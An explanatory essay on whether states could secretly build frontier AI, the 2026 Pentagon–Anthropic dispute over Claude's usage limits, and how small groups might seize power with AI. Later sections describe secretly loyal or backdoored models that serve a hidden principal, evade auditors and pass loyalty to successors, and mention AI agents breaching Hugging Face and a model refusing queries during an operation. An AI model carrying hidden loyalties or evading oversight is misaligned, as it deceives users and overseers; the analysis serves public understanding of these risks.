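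Against a secret programme, espionage is the most useful of the six methods, because it's the only one designed to work without the host government's cooperation. A defector could also approach a foreign government without any formal programme for doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes on enforcement, points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, any of whom might talk. Chinese projects can leak too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the laboratory DeepSeek, describes its computing infrastructure in detail.

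*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than large training runs because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space. Inspectors had more to find in past weapons programmes. A state could therefore develop new methods in secret long before it built anything large enough for satellite analysts to notice.

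### The chance that somebody talks

David Robert Grimes, then at Oxford, devised a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used it mainly to test claims such as the faked Moon landings, but it applies equally well to a secret project:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here L is the chance of a leak, t is the number of years, N is the number of people who know the secret and p is the chance that each of them leaks it in a given year. The chance that all N stay silent for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and uses the exponential to calculate the chance of at least one leak in t years.

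Grimes estimated p from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, allowed six years before exposure, and assumed the chance of a leak by then was at least one half. Solving the formula for p gives 0.00000409, or about four in a million. With that value, a secret shared by 129,000 people has a 71% chance of leaking within three years, and one shared by 1,000 people has a 1.2% chance.

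The first number roughly equals the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but the result is weak evidence about that project, because N should count only the few people who understood the secret. Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose everything, whereas the Manhattan Project survived many leaks.

The leak rate, p, is the weakest part of the calculation. Grimes estimated it from only three cases, all of them secrets that came out: PRISM, the Tuskegee study in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over forensic science at the FBI. This sample leaves out every secret that lasted. If nine other programmes had been as large as PRISM and stayed secret for as long, the leak rate across all ten would be about a tenth of his figure.

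Grimes accepts that this bias may exist, but replies that his other choices favoured the people keeping the secret. He has a point, because most of those 30,000 staff surely didn't know about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, p would be 30 times as high. His FBI case, with 500 people, gives a p of 0.000245. About 1,000 people worked on a large model, so his cases put the chance of a leak from such a project within three years anywhere from 1.2% to 48%.

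The formula also gives odd results for large groups, because its yearly leak rate can never exceed one. Even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent in each year instead changes the 71% figure to 79%. For 1,000 people, the two methods give almost the same answer.

### Several chances of detection from outside

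Even if all its staff stayed silent, a secret project could be exposed in other ways. If satellite images, chip records, electricity records and espionage each had an independent 15% chance of exposing it in any year, the project would stay hidden for one year with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, and for two years with probability 0.85⁸, or 27%. The 15% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real chances.

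In practice, the channels probably are not independent. A government that is good at hiding a building from satellites may also be good at disguising its chip purchases and catching spies. Suppose half of all secret projects are careful and half are careless, and each channel has a 5% chance a year of finding a careful project and a 25% chance of finding a careless one. The average is still 15%, but the chance of a project staying hidden for two years rises from 27% to 38%. If all four channels always succeed or fail together, they are no better than one, and that chance is 72%.

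Dependence between channels can also work against the government. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss but which only a few companies know how to build. Hiding from one channel would then increase the chance of detection through another. If no two channels found the project in the same year, their chances of detecting it would add up to 60% a year, leaving a 16% chance that it stayed hidden for two years.

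All these results depend heavily on how long the project has to stay hidden. With independent channels, the chance of concealment falls from 27% after two years to 14% after three. A state that already has a suitable building and chips would avoid much of the most dangerous period.

### Working inside commercial data centres

Borrowing compute from a company is probably the best way to hide a training run. The building already has its permits, chips and power connection, and it would look the same in satellite images whoever was using it. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, which puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 6% as much compute as OpenAI.

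China also has plenty of places for this. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 it had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 other large data centres. Many of these would be unsuitable for training a frontier model, but an outsider could not easily tell which of the suitable ones had a military customer.

The military would still need some of the company's engineers and managers to cooperate, though they might know only that a government customer had reserved part of the site. If the company was short of chips, other customers might notice that it had less to sell. A site's power draw can roughly indicate whether it is training a model or running one, but not who the model is for.

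A military could also divide the training among many smaller sites, which would be harder to detect by satellite. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at dividing training this way, making it harder for inspectors to find. But every additional site needs staff, which would increase the risk of leaks.

### Better algorithms and fewer people

More efficient algorithms reduce the hardware that a project has to hide. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes a million chips today would take about 110,000 in two years, which is near the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. They therefore expect detection to get harder. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently hold back a particular level of ability.

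However, companies would have the same algorithms and far more chips, so better algorithms are more likely to make a secret programme possible than to put it ahead. To get ahead, the military would need a method that nobody else had. Such a method might not stay exclusive for long, as GCHQ found with public-key cryptography. But if AI research was moving very fast, even a few months of exclusive use could be enough.

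AI could also do the work of many researchers, leaving fewer people who might leak. With the FBI figure, Grimes's formula gives a three-year risk of a leak of 48% for a group of 1,000 people and 7% for a group of 100. Baker and colleagues expect a project would still need leaders, people to supervise the AI, and staff to build and maintain its data centres. They also suggest requiring that AI systems used as engineers be trained to refuse work on forbidden projects and report them, though the people running a secret project could try to remove this training.

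AI systems that do researchers' work can also leak information by accident, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did in the NanoGPT contest. A military that wanted to replace its researchers with AI would first need a capable enough model, which at present would almost certainly have to come from a company.

### Stolen weights

A military that stole a trained model could skip the training run, which is the part most likely to need a very large site. It could then run the model on smaller groups of chips in several places. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send it in a little over two hours.

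Data centres can make this much harder by limiting how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, the same file would take about 93 days to send. Baker and colleagues propose secure clusters of this kind for inspectors, which would take in large amounts of data but let very little out. A company can't apply such a tight limit to everything, because customers expect answers and engineers have to move models between sites.

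Encryption also helps. Several chip designers offer Confidential Computing, which is meant to keep a model unreadable even to the owner of the machine it runs on. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also expresses doubt that today's AI chips could withstand an attack by a state. Neither encryption nor a slow connection would stop an employee with legitimate access to the weights from helping a foreign government. AI may also help attackers, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, which hosts models.

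The thief would get only the model as it was on the day of the theft. The company would keep its training methods, its unfinished successor and most of its compute. A military with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about one-seventeenth as many copies as OpenAI could with all its chips. On the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents used an average of about 410,000 tokens a second for 88 hours, so the number of copies makes a large difference to what a model can do.

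Theft is therefore a good way to catch up, but it does little to keep the thief ahead unless the thief can use the stolen model to improve AI faster than its makers do. This applies whether American agencies steal from a Chinese laboratory or Chinese agencies steal from an American one. Each government can also get models more easily from companies in its own country, by buying access or compelling them to hand over the weights.

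### Is there public evidence of a secret programme?

Epoch AI's public work on data centres and chips does not identify a secret frontier training programme in the United States or China, nor does the research on verifying AI agreements. Both countries' militaries use AI, but that is not evidence that either is secretly training its own frontier model.

The public record has large gaps. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites in its tracker held 44% of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had a dataset of more than 500 systems, an estimated 10% to 20% of those that existed. The two measures aren't quite the same, but coverage has probably improved a great deal. Most of the compute that Epoch doesn't track is presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody is trying to hide.

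Hearing nothing about a secret programme should reassure you more if such a programme would be likely to come to light. Suppose you began by giving a two-year-old programme a 10% chance of existing. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 3% if you thought the programme had a 27% chance of staying hidden, but only to about 7% if you thought that chance was 72%.

Those figures apply only if whoever found the programme would tell the public. British and American intelligence kept what they knew about Biopreparat from the public, and an agency that found a rival's secret AI programme might do the same. If half of all discoveries stayed secret, even the more reassuring calculation would give almost 7%.

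## Could a government take control of what a company has built?

A government can usually buy access to a company's best model. The harder case is when the company refuses some of the government's intended uses. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two such uses of Claude. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and replaced its model in about seven months, but never made the company accept its terms.

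### From customer to owner

Between buying access and owning the company, a government can take several steps, and it can combine them.

| Step | What the government can see | What it can command | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | What other customers see, plus anything the contract adds | Uses that the terms allow | Its own prompts and purposes |
| Military version of a model | How that version behaves on the government's networks | Changes that the company agrees to make | What the model does there, even from its maker |
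| Security clearances | The backgrounds of staff and owners | Who may do classified work, and where | The classified work itself |
| Procurement pressure | Whatever the company concedes | Nothing directly, but it can make refusal expensive | Little, since the company can complain or sue |
| Defense Production Act | Information that it demands from the industry | Priority for its own orders, and possibly more | Confidential business information |
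| Centralised project | All frontier research in the country | Research aims, security and release | The newest models, though not the project's existence |
| Nationalisation | Everything the company owns or has recorded | Everything except the loyalty of the staff | The same, though people would notice the takeover |

Security clearances help a government keep a company's work secret more than they help it control that work. Employees on a classified project can go to prison for describing it, so a well-known company can do some of its work in secret while still selling chatbots to the public.

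Officials can also ask to see a model they have not bought. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that asks developers to give agencies access to their newest models for 30 days before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the scheme is voluntary and that the National Security Agency defines which models count. The scheme lets officials learn more of what a company knows, but like most rules for developers, it applies only when a company plans a release.

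### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already working with the American military when the dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

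Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

Only the contract bound the Pentagon to those two limits. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. If somebody at the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it through the press, if at all.

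In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

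The surveillance argument is the more durable of the two because it will still hold as models improve. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law never restricted a practice because it used to be impossible. But the Pentagon also had a reasonable argument, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but have no say over a supplier's moral objections, and a supplier that can refuse in peacetime might also refuse during a war.

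Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work.

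The government gave Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain designation that governments had historically kept for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as it forbade contractors to use the company. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

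### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

The government had first argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into models that the military had already installed. It dropped that argument because Anthropic has no such access, and its remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond, and wrongly applied a law against sabotage to a disagreement. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only a few days earlier. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge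 Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* noted.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition hinges "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges cited one agency where Claude had turned down queries from researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms. A model that refused to work in the middle of an operation could cause deaths, whatever its maker intended.

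The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the other statute, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the appeals court rejected the free-speech and due-process arguments that had persuaded Lin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that, in practice, the government needed to win only one of the cases. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

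If the appeals court's ruling stands, a defense secretary could also make much the same case against any other AI developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. Every developer trains its own models, and most train them to refuse some requests.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for that forecast unless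 we also know how often the court left such rulings in place.

### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon began moving work away from Anthropic before the judges ruled. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system that the software company Palantir runs, had moved months earlier. After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using all Anthropic products.

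Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its replacements. More usefully, he said that relying on any single model had been a mistake, because the leading model changes so often.

GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work, gained two products at the end of August: ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for military staff, and Grok for Government, xAI's range of models for public agencies. Both are commercial models that their makers have adapted to government security rules, rather than separate and more advanced military systems. They may be less useful than what the public has. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the restrictions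 on GenAI.mil rather than the model, since he could not build agents there or connect the model to his email.

The Pentagon also wanted models that refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed to develop military prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". An updated version of OpenAI's contract, also worth up to $200 million, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded version, with the same contract number, on February 6.

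OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard this while the Pentagon looked into it. The documents therefore show what the Pentagon asked for, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

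The clause matters because a company can limit a model either by contract, as Anthropic did, or by training it to refuse. A government that removes the contractual limit may still have a model that refuses, and a government that gets the refusals trained out no longer depends on the company's terms of use. Outsiders could read about the contract change in a court file, but they would have no way to see that the model had been retrained.

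### What a refusal is worth

Anthropic's refusal did not prevent either use. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and the Pentagon gave them the work. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. It could afford to refuse because most of its business lay elsewhere, but a company that depended on defence contracts would have had much less choice.

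The government could replace Claude because several rivals had models about as good, but the switch still took about seven months, during a war. If Anthropic had been far ahead, the replacements would have been worse, and the government might have found a seven-month delay intolerable.

As a company's lead grows, it gains bargaining power, but the government also has more reason to compel it instead of bargaining. Hegseth's two threats against Anthropic illustrate this, since he could exclude the company if Claude was replaceable and compel it if Claude was not.

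He chose the first, so nobody knows whether the second, the Defense Production Act, would have worked. The 1950 act lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and demand information from it. President Biden used the act in 2023 to order developers to report large training runs and safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Forcing a company to drop its conditions of use would go further. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that it already had the model, with no technical barrier in it, and was only asking to delete two sentences.

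Even a complete victory in court would have given the Pentagon only the model as it stood. Training the next one would require people who know how to do it, and they can resign. Although the government could easily enforce an order to hand over files, it would struggle to make researchers come up with good ideas.

### Three plans that resemble a government project

The best-known forecast of a government takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies or decide alone what to do with it. He imagined an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to a military seizure. The leading laboratories and cloud companies would join a common venture more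 or less voluntarily, the core researchers would move into a secure facility, and officials would take charge.

His deadline has not passed, and the Pentagon's threats in February fit the mood he described. But the government then expelled the company that would not cooperate and bought from several competitors, which is nearly the opposite of pulling them all into one venture.

In 2024 the US-China Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but its plan would have left AI companies private and made them richer. It asked Congress to authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment the highest priority rating in the system that ranks defence orders. The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme.

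Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also invoked the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025) describes the mission as a single platform that combines federal scientific data with the Energy Department's supercomputers, under the energy secretary and the White House science office. The platform is meant to train models for scientific research and let AI agents plan and test hypotheses. The following month, the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The order makes the government a better-equipped partner and customer, but it did not merge these companies, take their models' weights or stop them training their own frontier models.

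### One Western project or several?

A centralised project would go much further than any of these, since only one organisation in the country or alliance would train frontier models. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought were very unsure but leaned against the idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

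A single American project would end the race between Western companies, which would no longer cut corners to release first. It could also gain a larger lead over China and use some of that time to work on safety. But China might see the project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think the overall effect on racing is unclear.

The extra lead is easy to overestimate. If three equal companies pooled their chips, the new project would have three times the compute each had before. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling about every seven months, so a threefold increase equals around eleven months of growth. A merger could lose much of that benefit if it spent most of a year on clearances, new buildings and disagreements over whose methods to use. It would also end the rivalry that has driven the companies so far.

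Security seems to be the best argument for merging, because one site is easier to guard than three. Suppose spies have a 20% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three companies, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 49% (1 − 0.8³). A single project with a 30% risk would be clearly safer, but it would also be the most attractive target in the world, and if its risk rose above 49%, the merger would have made theft more likely. The thief would also get a better model. The wartime Manhattan Project was a single project with military guards, and Soviet spies still obtained its most valuable design. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government could help several companies improve their security without merging them.

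The strongest argument against a single Western project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell something close to their best models, so customers, other companies and other parts of government are never very far behind. A single project would have no Western rival to pressure it to release anything. Its leaders could have a much larger advantage over everybody else, and fewer people would be able to object.

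The events of 2026 support the argument for having several projects. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company with other customers, its lawyers could force the government to explain itself, and the public could read the explanation. In a single state project, the same disagreement would have been between officials and their staff, out of public view. But the dispute also shows the limit of the argument. With enough competitors, a government refused by one company can ask another, so having several projects protects the public only against uses that all of the leading companies refuse.

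### The case for public ownership, and against it

Advocates of nationalisation argue that the owners of AI companies, whom nobody elected, should not decide when to build a system that could threaten whole countries. A government that owned all the leading laboratories could also stop them racing without negotiating, and it would have no share price to protect. Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control the technology.

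This argument depends on the government being more careful than the companies. In the Anthropic dispute, the state wanted fewer limits. Public ownership would have removed the one party that objected and given Claude to whoever held office. A country with an independent regulator, an active legislature and courts that can see classified evidence might get the advantages that Jennings wants, but a country that transferred the companies to its president would not.

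Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes central control more generally. He has argued for years that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. In 2023 he warned that drastic controls on AI could create serious dangers of their own. Applied to nationalisation, his view implies that a state monopoly would slow useful work and expose everyone to one institution's mistakes. His argument is persuasive for ordinary software but weaker for a technology whose first serious harm might be irreversible.

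Both camps draw on the history of nuclear weapons, which is a poor guide to AI. The American government funded the atomic bomb from the beginning and owned the factories, so it had nothing to confiscate. AI companies built their models with private money, and millions of people already use them. A bomb also has one main purpose and a test that shows whether it works, while a frontier model is a product, a research tool and a weapon at once, and has no clear point at which it is finished. A government could lock up plutonium without disrupting ordinary businesses, but locking up frontier models would shut down a large part of the software industry.

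The American railways and steel mills are closer precedents. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 and ran them until March 1920, paying the owners, who kept the title. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The American government can therefore take control of an industry without owning it, but a president who tried it alone would be on weak legal ground. Ownership would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires fair compensation. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion, twice what Berg and Ho's imagined national project would spend in a year. Ownership would add rather little, because the government can already buy the companies' models, give their staff security clearances and intimidate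 their management.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the newest American body, has less power than its name suggests. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, a week after he persuaded leading AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on policing themselves. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

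Their task is to coordinate federal policy so that America keeps its lead, and to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and the operators of critical infrastructure. The Force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that under its charter the Force must review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Those authorities probably do not allow a centralised project or a takeover, either of which would almost certainly need a new law.

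The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the proper role of the federal government. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is about February 1, 2027. The clearest sign of progress so far is the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5. It will coordinate AI-related investigations and prosecutions and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's founding memorandum concentrates on protecting American AI from foreign states and criminals, and on advising against burdensome regulation.

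## How could a small group use exclusive control to take power?

A president who took over every AI company would still depend on people who could refuse his orders. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power and water. Kapp fled within a week. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and others tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

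Refusing orders works when enough people refuse at once. A soldier who expects everyone else to obey has little reason to risk his life by refusing alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that soldiers in mature democracies support their institutions and expect other soldiers to as well, so hardly anyone attempts a coup. Coups were easier elsewhere. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions could be enough if the rest of the army stayed out.

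Davidson and his co-authors ask what would happen if the plotters did not need even those battalions. Their report explains how an elite could come to control the machines, which Kaczynski never did when he imagined an elite that no longer needed anyone's labour. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, as well as robots that can replace soldiers. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI that can hack at that level looks much closer than robots that can replace soldiers.

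### Doing without supporters

An institution could openly build its AI workforce to obey its leader without anyone planning a coup at the time. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think further ethical limits would slow the work. In another, an army in a hurry buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. Each decision has an ordinary justification, but together they remove the people who might have refused the leader's orders.

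A **secret loyalty** is harder to notice. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as a disposition, deliberately instilled in a model, to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the model's users, operators or auditors. The actor, whom researchers call the principal, might be an executive, a company or a foreign state. Some loyalties would appear only in response to a password or a particular subject. Others would affect everything the model did, and the model would choose how best to help the principal.

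The nearest public example of a secret loyalty is Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Musk's company xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. If that is right, it was not a true secret loyalty, because nobody built it in on purpose. Even so, a widely used product was favouring its owner's views, and users had not been told.

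A model's loyalty to one person becomes much more dangerous once AI does most AI research. A model that helps to build its successor could pass its loyalty on, and later versions could end up in ministries and armies that had never dealt with that person. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* therefore dates the potential for catastrophe from when AI matches human experts at AI research. At present, people would still have to do a lot of the work, and any of them might notice or object.

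A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. Companies already restrict models that are good at hacking, for sound reasons. But chief executives and heads of state can ask for exceptions, and as AI replaces researchers, fewer employees need access to the newest model. Forethought worries that a handful of people could end up with millions of expert AI workers while legislators and judges had only last year's public product. Such a group could also use its AI to gain the other advantages, by asking it how to get obedient systems into government or by having it build in loyalties that weaker auditors couldn't find.

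### What a president, a general and a chief executive would each lack

A head of state already has legal authority and a claim to command the armed forces, but depends on subordinates who interpret orders, delay them or leak them. AI officials need not do any of this. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it lacks the staff to exercise, such as by investigating every opponent for every minor offence. A president could weaken the courts and the legislature one legal step at a time, without an open military coup for people to resist. This seems the most likely route, because it needs no robots or secret technology.

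Military commanders have weapons and trained soldiers but no legal right to rule, and their soldiers may refuse to help them seize power. Current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are lawful. If the army replaces the operators with AI too, nobody will be responsible for this check unless the system's designers have assigned it to the machines or to another human authority. Officers who all rely on the same AI adviser are also vulnerable, because whoever controls the adviser could persuade each of them that the others had already joined a coup.

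A company leader would get the newest model first and know the most about it, but has no police, army or public office. The leader would therefore have to take power less directly, either through secretly loyal AI systems that the state adopts or through economic power so great that the state cannot resist it. Forethought's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* nevertheless considers company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties, because executives and technical leaders have access to the training systems, may be able to bypass monitoring, and will be among the last people in the company whom AI replaces.

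Davidson and his co-authors mostly treat these three leaders separately, but the leaders could also help one another. A president could offer a company protection from regulators and a monopoly on government work, and in return its chief executive could offer AI that would not refuse the president's orders.

### How a lead grows

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a **decisive strategic advantage** as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A coup requires much less, because the plotters have to overcome only the people in their own country who would resist them. Researchers at Forethought think, however, that seizing the country with the best AI could later give the plotters power over the rest of the world.

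The size of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving and how many months ahead the leader is. If capability doubles every T months and both projects follow the same path, a project that is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its rival's capability.

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
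| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A rival can therefore stay exactly six months behind while the gap in capability grows. The gap grows faster if the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's research. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every two months, while a rival that started six months behind still takes four months. After a year, the leader has gone from 2.8 times as capable as the rival to about 23 times, and the rival would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has already reached. The leader could also use its profits to buy more chips, lobby for rules that burden its competitors, or even sabotage them.

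Leaks shrink the leader's lead. If spies or departing employees bring a rival from six months behind to one month behind, the ratio between them falls from 64 to two. The same security that protects the public from thieves can therefore also help a small group stay ahead.

### Why 64 times the capability is not 64 times the power

The formula gives a ratio but not the quantity that is doubling. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long does not give its owner 64 times as many soldiers, votes or factories. Suppose a new weapon takes six months to design and 18 months to build and test. If AI makes the design work 64 times faster and changes nothing else, the project still takes just over 18 months instead of 24, which is only about a third faster.

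A group with the stronger technology may also be unable or unwilling to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had every atomic bomb in the world, yet the Soviet Union still brought eastern Europe under communist rule and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first, and their leaders did not want another world war.

However, a small lead in capability can give a disproportionate advantage if it crosses an important threshold. A project whose model was only twice as good as its rivals' might be able to break into systems that no other model could break into or repair. Physical bottlenecks also matter less when the plotters only need to take control of an existing force.

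Forethought's reply to the bottleneck objection is roughly that plotters would not need to automate a whole army if a few battalions' worth of machines could keep the other forces from intervening. This argument is persuasive for an army that has already bought large numbers of autonomous weapons. It also explains why Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for killing without a human decision concerned more than one model's accuracy, though Anthropic defended the refusal mainly on grounds of reliability.

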